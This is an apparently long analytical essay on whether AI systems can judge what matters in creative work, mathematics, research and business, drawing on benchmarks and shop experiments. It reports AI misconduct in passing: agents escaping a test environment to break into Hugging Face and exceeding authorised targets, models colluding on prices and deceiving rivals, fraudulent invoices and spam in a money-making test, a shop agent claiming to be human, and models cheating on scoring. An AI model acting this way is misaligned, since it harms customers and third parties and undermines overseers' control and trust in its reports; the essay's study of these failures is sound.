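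Tests that judge works one at a time can also miss a loss of variety across them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, some for up to five, and the rest worked alone. Judges rated the stories by writers with up to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty than those by writers who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were more like one another because the suggestions all came from the same model.

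The same could happen to selection if many editors relied on one model's recommendations. Sahoo treats AI choosing what reaches people as a separate danger to culture from AI producing it. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is evidence only about production, since people judged the stories.

### Mathematics

All these experiments used models that are now obsolete. The most impressive recent results come from mathematics, where a computer can check an answer written in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

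Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and must submit a complete proof or disproof in Lean. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved. This count includes solutions by outsiders, with or without AI, and attempts with larger budgets, so it is not any model's score. The change is still quick. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main website on Erdős's problems, estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five of this calibre.

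Bloom also chose the 68 problems, looking for ones whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark therefore tests whether AI can answer questions that an expert has already judged worth asking. Epoch's other collection of unsolved problems relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort problems by significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

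OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October was much larger. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Once again the model did not choose its problems, and the company decided which results were worth publishing.

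Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many results, but a company representative said about half were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, which would be a good record if final, but they reflect only the first round of corrections, from OpenAI's own audit. The independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

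A correct proof may also be of little use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. As a journal editor, he said, he would have thrown it away. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians often value a proof for the techniques and further questions it gives them. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow has much less value, although other people or systems may be able to rewrite it clearly later.

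AI's ability to produce answers easily also affects the people who choose the questions. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Two mathematicians working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Willison quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao thinks researchers may stop sharing promising directions. If he is right, a mathematician could judge well which problem is ready to be solved and still lose the credit to whoever has the most computing power.

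### The disputed enzyme

A finding by Anthropic's biology laboratory is closer to a test of selection. In September, the company announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a widely used tool for editing genes.

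Researchers usually search large collections of DNA with software that sorts genes by features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that such software misses oddities its designers did not anticipate. A human expert can notice them but can't read billions of sequences. The Anthropic team asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, collected 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, investigated it and filed a report for human scientists to review.

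Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, as saying that the AI "had to use its own judgement about what was interesting in the data". That seems fair, but the judgement was modest. People chose the enzyme family and the database. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR because of its unusual repeats, so a model that had read about CRISPR had good reason to find repeats interesting. In Boden's terms, this is quite well-directed exploration.

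Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. He had shared drafts and analyses with Claude during that time. He fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on user transcripts and knew of no published work on the system. Scripps News reports that Mestre told CNN he could not show that the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that his unpublished research contributed.

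The dispute affects both who gets credit and whether Claude showed scientific taste. If Claude had no access to Mestre's work, the finding was new to Claude, though not new in history, and Claude picked out in a day something that a specialist had considered worth four years of work. That would be good evidence that it did. If Mestre's material did reach the model, or if the scientists steered the search closely, most of that evidence disappears. Outsiders can't settle this, partly because Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts.

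Nobody yet knows whether the discovery is valuable either. Anthropic updated its announcement in late October and still describes the system's function as unknown. Sudre said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

### Research without an answer to check

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that agents cannot yet do open-ended research on two case studies, which are the clearest test of research judgement so far. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

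The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, graphics processors for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments and methods "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

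The agents started with reasonable ideas, close to the authors' own first approaches, but went wrong in deciding which ones to keep. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the results were poor, and settled for something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed to rethink the design, but they added caveats instead. The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave all the criticisms similar weight. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient, and both agents cited its favourable review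 in their final reports.

The study used only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, had also argued publicly that AI would not quickly replace skilled people. But the team published the reviews and tried one question again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. The result is fairly strong evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about those of 2028. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger study with newer models.

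### Why a reliable check matters so much

AI did better on the Erdős problems than on the rejected papers because a computer can recognise a good solution to those problems, so a system can make many bad attempts and keep the one that works.

Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is good. With a perfect checker, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one good candidate, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. If a judge instead accepts every good candidate but also a fraction *f* of the bad ones, the share of accepted candidates that are good is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*f*). That share is only about 9% if the judge accepts one bad candidate in ten, and only about 50% if the judge accepts one in a hundred. Generating more candidates does not change these percentages.

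A good proof checker can replace much of the judgement a mathematician would use to decide which attempts are worth continuing. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever its proof passes or its code runs correctly. The nearest equivalent for a novel is readers' approval, which is slow and expensive to collect and varies from person to person. A model trained to win quick approval may learn to write poems that casual readers enjoy and poets find dull. Business strategy is even harder to check, because a company enters a market once, waits years for the result, and never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

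Mathematics still needs some human judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but somebody has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, as Bloom did for the Epoch problems that software had translated. Neither Lean nor any other proof checker can determine whether a theorem is interesting. Without a formal proof, checking is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, concedes that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

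AI reviewers might eventually provide a usable check on research. Kirgis and colleagues note that a system that could reliably judge research would allow rapid progress, because developers could train other systems to satisfy it. Their AI reviewers rejected bad papers, which is encouraging, but the study contained no good AI paper, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

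Human taste is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Organisations deciding whether to use AI will compare it with the people they can hire, so they may prefer it even if its taste is not especially good.

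### Whether AI only recombines human work

One objection is that a system trained on human work can only rearrange it. Some famous claims of AI discovery have supported this objection. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found solutions that other people had already published and that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it presented as progress on long-standing open problems. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

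Recombining existing ideas can be creative. Boden counts it as one of three kinds of creativity, and mathematicians, like AI, learn from other people's work. The paper on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes solutions ranging from those that reproduce existing work to those that recombine known techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. It adds that placing a particular solution in this range can be hard.

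A mathematical result from May 2026 seems to belong towards the creative end. Erdős had conjectured that, among points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this about 80 years later. One mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited the model with "ingenious ideas", and another, Jacob Tsimerman, had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. Some systems also learn without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go extremely well from the rules and games against itself, but this was possible only because the rules determine who wins.

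The objection is stronger if it is limited to transformation. In the cases above, AI answered questions that people had set, in fields whose rules people had made. None shows AI starting a new branch of mathematics or a new style of art that people then took up. This may partly reflect what researchers have tested, since a benchmark of existing problems doesn't test whether a model can pose better ones. Very few people transform a field either. Most designers, scriptwriters and scientists earn their living by combining and exploring, so AI limited to those could still displace them.

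### Whether choosing what matters needs a stake

Another objection is that only someone with something to lose can decide what matters. A researcher picks her question knowing she could lose five years to a bad one, whereas an AI system loses nothing if it chooses badly.

Kirgis and colleagues' agents offer some support for this. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and with papers that did not meet their own standard for acceptance. A doctoral student whose career depended on the result would probably have kept going. But having no career to protect may also have helped the agents report their results honestly. When the data went against claims that would have made their papers more marketable, the agents dropped those claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, as people under pressure to publish sometimes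 do.

The best argument that AI could make good creative judgements without anything mattering to it is that people can judge well for others without caring about the same things. A literary agent who never reads romance for pleasure can still recognise a romance novel that will delight its readers, because she has learned what they care about. An AI system could learn the same thing from a long record of readers' choices, if that record accurately showed what matters to them.

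This reply works better for selecting an answer than for setting the question. Suppose a town has money for either a library or a swimming pool, and residents disagree about which to build. Software might accurately predict who would use each one, but that wouldn't determine whose wishes should count for more. The residents have a good claim to keep that decision because they will pay for the building and live with it. But their claim doesn't show that AI would choose badly, and it wouldn't stop the council from following the software's recommendation to avoid an argument.

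## Whether AI can make decisions on its own

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) separate prediction from judgment in decisions. To choose between a library and a swimming pool, for example, a council needs a forecast of who would use each one and a view of how much those people's wishes matter. The economists treat recent AI as an improvement in prediction. They use "judgment" only for working out what each outcome would be worth, which is narrower than decision-making judgement because it leaves out choosing the action.

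### What a forecast leaves undecided

Suppose a risky action gains *B* if it succeeds and loses *C* if it fails, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the action gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. That is more than zero when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*), which is the threshold for acting.

A company is considering a product launch with a 40% chance of success. Success would bring in $3 million and failure would cost $1 million, so launching is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. The company should therefore launch. But if the product fails, the people who built it will lose their jobs, and someone values that harm at $2 million. Counting it raises the loss to $3 million and the threshold to 50%, so with the same forecast the company should not launch.

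The company launches only if it counts the harm to its staff at less than half its full value. If the staff would suffer the same harm even when the launch succeeded, say from months of night work, the gain would shrink to $1 million and the launch would need a 75% chance of success to be worthwhile. A better forecast could change the decision by moving the estimated chance of success from 40% to the other side of the threshold, but it can't determine how much weight the staff deserve.

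Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so better forecasts make it more worthwhile to work out the payoffs. But this takes effort, because somebody has to think about each situation that might arise. When there are very many situations, they conclude, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it allows automated decisions. A manager who decides case by case can wait for the forecast and then think about that one situation, while a system that acts alone needs a value for every situation it meets, including those nobody foresaw.

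Somebody or something has to supply these values. The owner could write them down, but Chin and colleagues point out that goals are often vague or never put into words. The system could infer them from the company's past decisions, but then a company that has ignored its staff's losses for twenty years will get a system that ignores them too. Otherwise the values come from how the developer trained the system, and the owner may never learn what they are.

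In *A modest proposal for the use of AI*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2026) argues, half in jest, that top executives would be easier to replace than the people below them. Executives already decide from aggregated figures and from options that others have prepared, she says, so it matters less that AI has no feel for the work. One reader replied with a story about a general manager at General Electric who was considering a design change that would help the manufacturing department but burden the drafting department. He told them to work out what it would save and what it would cost, and said he would decide when he had the numbers. The reader thought a rat could do this if it were rewarded for choosing the bigger of two piles of beans.

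The rat could do it only because other people had already decided what went into each pile. Another reader applied this to AI, concluding that whoever has the power to choose the system, adjust it and select its data would be the real top management. They would also have a new way to avoid blame.

### Formulas and forecasters

Machines have long been good at the predictive part of decisions. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially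 better in 33–47% of the studies, and experts in only 6–16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person they were assessing.

One likely reason is consistency. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas a tired psychiatrist may not.

These studies covered only questions whose outcomes researchers could later look up. People had chosen which outcome to predict and which facts to record, so the formula took over just one part of the decision. A parole board that accepts a formula's estimate of a 30% risk of reoffending still has to weigh a possible crime against another year of somebody's life in prison. Meehl also described a case where an expert should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but he has just broken his leg, anyone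 who knows about the leg will make a better prediction. Formulas leave out rare facts like this because nobody thought to include them.

Language models change that comparison. They can read the note about the broken leg and understand why it matters, even if nobody planned for it. But they may be less consistent than the formula, since two runs of the same agent can give different answers.

Organisations can also be slow to hand decisions to whatever predicts best. Seventy years after Meehl, psychiatrists and parole boards still make many of the decisions he studied. This is partly because professionals resisted, but also because a formula couldn't do the rest of the job, such as interviewing the patient or explaining the decision. An AI agent can attempt much of that work, so the delay may be shorter this time.

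Forecasting contests use questions whose answers nobody can know yet, so they directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

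On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing contest, the best language model scored 0.101 in October 2025. Superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier contests, scored 0.081 (lower is better). The institute calculated that if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' lead in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of a lasting human advantage. Even if models matched them, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do much better.

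### AI in charge of a business

Running a business, unlike answering separate forecasting questions, means dealing with the consequences of earlier choices, so several groups have tested whether AI can make a long series of connected decisions.

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car company and compared it with 344 people, including students and bank executives. They reported in the *Harvard Business Review* that it beat the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than the top students, because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a market collapse in a pandemic. GPT-4o is long obsolete, but it is still worth testing newer models for this weakness, because a system can perform very well in ordinary years and fail in a crisis.

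Andon Labs, a start-up that studies whether AI can run businesses, created the best-known continuing test, *Vending-Bench 2*. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The model's score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs.

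Every model failed the first version of the test when it came out in late 2024, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French article on the company. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress and declared its business metaphysically impossible. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had finished the harder second version with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The top score had been rising by about $822 a month.

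How AI compares with people depends on which people. Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline on the original test in May 2025. For the second version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. If AI results rose by $822 a month, the gap would take nearly five years to close. That projection is uncertain because the $63,000 is an estimate and AI progress could easily speed up or slow down in that time.

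Real customers are harder to deal with. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

The second phase used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic also made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thought the procedures were among the most effective changes, which suggests that some early failures came from a lack of ordinary office procedures.

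Adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Seymour reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

In other failures, the agents missed facts that most managers would know or check. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the company's chief executive.

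*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". In practice, people stocked the shelves, acted as intermediaries for any payment to a supplier, and rescued the agent, Claudius, from bad deals. The shop is evidence that AI can make many of a business's choices, but weaker evidence that it can make them without people there to step in.

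In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with human staff and an AI manager called Luna. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the goods, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. Less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely.

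etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months, the shop run by the AI agent Luna had just over $60,000 left. It had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for running Luna. Some of the mistakes were plainly Luna's, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But rent was $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, nearly twice the shop's revenue, so a human manager might have lost money there too. Without a matching shop run by a person, nobody can tell how much of the loss was due to bad decisions.

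Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes how an AI manager at Andon's café ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The model could presumably have explained what a stove is for, but it failed to take the kitchen's equipment into account when ordering. A person standing in that kitchen would do so without thinking.

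AI has done worst when it also had to decide what business to start. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models come up with their own business ideas and try to sell to real customers. The published standings list fifteen businesses, including a translation service and one selling same-day funeral programmes. They had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these small losses don't prove much, but ten of the fifteen had made no sales.

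Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test that gave each of seven models $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Another model was inactive for over 40 hours. Three days is too short to tell whether a system can build a business, but the test did show what some models would do when told only to make money.

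### Values that nobody chose

Luna's most revealing decisions were about staff. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and did nothing for months. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to look for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In July another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue".

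Luna forgot the policy because of a memory failure, but its leniency is harder to classify. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the first employee much sooner. The employees may well have preferred Luna. Whether Luna was too lenient depends on how much a late opening matters compared with someone's job, which the instruction to make a profit did not settle.

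The answer probably came from the model's training. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it run a shop like "a friend who just wants to be nice". An owner hiring a human manager can ask about her approach to discipline and check her references, but one using an AI manager gets whatever approach the developer's training produced, as does every other business using the same model.

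Competition could then favour more ruthless models. According to etailment, Petersson pointed to tests in which such models made more money. If firms compare AI managers only by profit, they will tend to choose the ruthless ones, even if no owner means to treat staff badly. In the launch example, this is like leaving the $2 million of harm out of the calculation because it doesn't appear in the accounts.

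*Vending-Bench* has the same gap because it scores models only on their bank balance. In a competitive version, models run rival machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition authorities would treat such an agreement between real firms as a serious offence. *Andon Labs lance Pion* adds that Anthropic took earlier findings of collusion and deception into account when it trained Claude Opus 4.8, which then deceived less. The change is welcome, but it also means that a developer changed how ethically its customers' agents do business without those customers having to decide anything.

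People may not notice when an AI system represents them badly. In April 2026, according to the same article, Claude negotiated real sales for 69 Anthropic employees without human intervention, completing 186 deals for goods worth about $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, and performance differed sharply between them, but the participants did not notice. Davidson's case for keeping people in charge assumes that they will have capable AI working for them. Someone with a worse AI might lose a little on every deal and still be satisfied with the AI.

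### Reliability over long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI can complete. It times people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is much shorter. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

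The newest models can do far more. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

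The success rate an agent needs for delegation to be worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 whenever it does a job correctly and costs the firm $200 whenever it fails. The firm gains from delegating if the agent succeeds more than 200/(50 + 200), or 80%, of the time. That threshold falls to 50% if a failure costs $50 and rises to about 99% if it costs $5,000.

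An agent with a long 50% horizon can have a much shorter one at that standard. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task and has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about 13 hours and its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon fell more between 50% and 80% than this model predicts.

The firm may also set the threshold too low. If a failure costs $5,000 but customers bear $4,800 of that, the firm loses only $200. It will profit from using an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, though the firm and its customers together would be better off if it waited for one that succeeds more than 99% of the time.

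Long tasks are hard because small errors accumulate. If each step has the same independent chance of success and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is the chance of success at each step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
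| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will usually fail at a 100-step task because errors compound. For the same reason, AI can improve quickly on long tasks. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% is hardly noticeable in a single step, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

Real agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that makes errors 1% of the time but repairs nine out of ten does as well as one with an error rate of 0.1%. A year on *Vending-Bench 2* takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message had a 0.1% chance of containing an error that ruined the business, only about 5% of runs would get through the first 3,000. The leading models do far better than that, so they must either recover from most mistakes or very rarely make a fatal one. Repair works best when the agent can see that something has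 gone wrong. An agent can easily tell that a vending machine is empty, but it may never detect that a dismissal was unfair.

Models sometimes cheat on a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which makes their horizons harder to interpret. Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of the same length, a model completes 40 properly, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. If the testers count cheating as success, the model passes 60% of the time and its 50% horizon is longer than those tasks. If they count it as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter. METR's June 2026 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how testers count cheating, and METR does not consider the figure robust. For a firm deciding whether to delegate, cheating is worse than an ordinary failure because the firm can redo a job that visibly failed but may act on a result that only looks finished.

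METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement than on a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task has a neutral standard, because METR's staff have their own ideas about what makes an evaluation useful and philosophers often disagree about arguments. Still, the results agree with what Kirgis and colleagues found when agents tried open-ended research. They also come from an organisation that has documented AI's progress more prominently than almost any other.

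The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizons mislead people about ordinary work, because tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He writes that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give better models messier work, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve. That would help explain the slow growth, but it wouldn't make the agents any more dependable on the work people want done.

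### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also complete its task by doing something nobody authorised. Several agents did so in 2026, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

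This is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed the test and sells the model. Even a model with zero violations in 100 independent trials could have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, a company that gave the agent 1,000 comparable tasks a day might see about 30 violations.

The improvement did not reliably carry over to the next models either, as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes its successor as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted and prone to "mission creep". He also thinks it is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's assessment, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

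A firm that trusts an AI agent is trusting a particular version of it. A human purchasing manager who has been honest for ten years will probably be honest next month, but an AI purchasing manager may be running on a different model by then, under the same name and with the same access to the company's money. If so, its record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave, and the firm has a reason to test it again before letting it act without approval.

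Firms can limit what an agent is able to do, as well as tell it what it may do. A payment card with a $500 limit, for example, stops an agent from spending more even if it ignores an instruction not to, unless it finds a way round the limit. Such limits can fail, as in the Hugging Face break-in, when agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

An AI agent's rare violations can matter more than its usual success rate. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 on every order, but once in 10,000 orders it does something unauthorised that costs $1 million. The violations cost an average of $100 per order, so the firm loses money by delegating. If the firm can limit the damage to $100,000, the average cost falls to $10 and delegating saves money. But a manager who judged the agent by its first thousand orders would have about a 90% chance of seeing no violation, and then she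 couldn't tell from those orders whether delegating would save or lose money.

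## Whether human review preserves control

If a manager can't tell from an AI agent's first thousand orders whether the agent is safe, she could approve every later order herself. She would have final approval of each purchase, but she would be making the decisions only if she understood the orders well enough to refuse the bad ones.

She could also let the orders go out and check a sample afterwards, or set rules in advance, such as a list of permitted suppliers, and let the agent choose within them. Approving each order gives her a veto, which is useful only when she notices something wrong. Checking a sample won't stop a bad order, but it can show her that the agent has got worse. Rules cover whole classes of orders, including ones she never sees, but they don't account for whatever she failed to foresee. People who call for a "human in the loop" usually mean approval of each case, which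 takes the most work.

### When approving every case adds errors

In a hypothetical agency, AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Reviewers check every decision. They catch 60% of the errors, but they also overturn 5% of the correct decisions. They fix 120 errors and create 490 new ones, so the agency ends the day with 570 wrong decisions instead of 200. At five minutes a case, the review takes 833 hours, or about 105 people working eight hours each.

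Suppose reviewers correct 60% of an AI's errors but wrongly overturn 5% of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, review removes errors from 0.6*e* of all decisions and adds them to 0.05(1 − *e*). It reduces total errors only if *e* is above 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Reviewers whose skill stays the same therefore do more harm as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers who still correct 60% of its errors reduce the total only if they overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct decisions.

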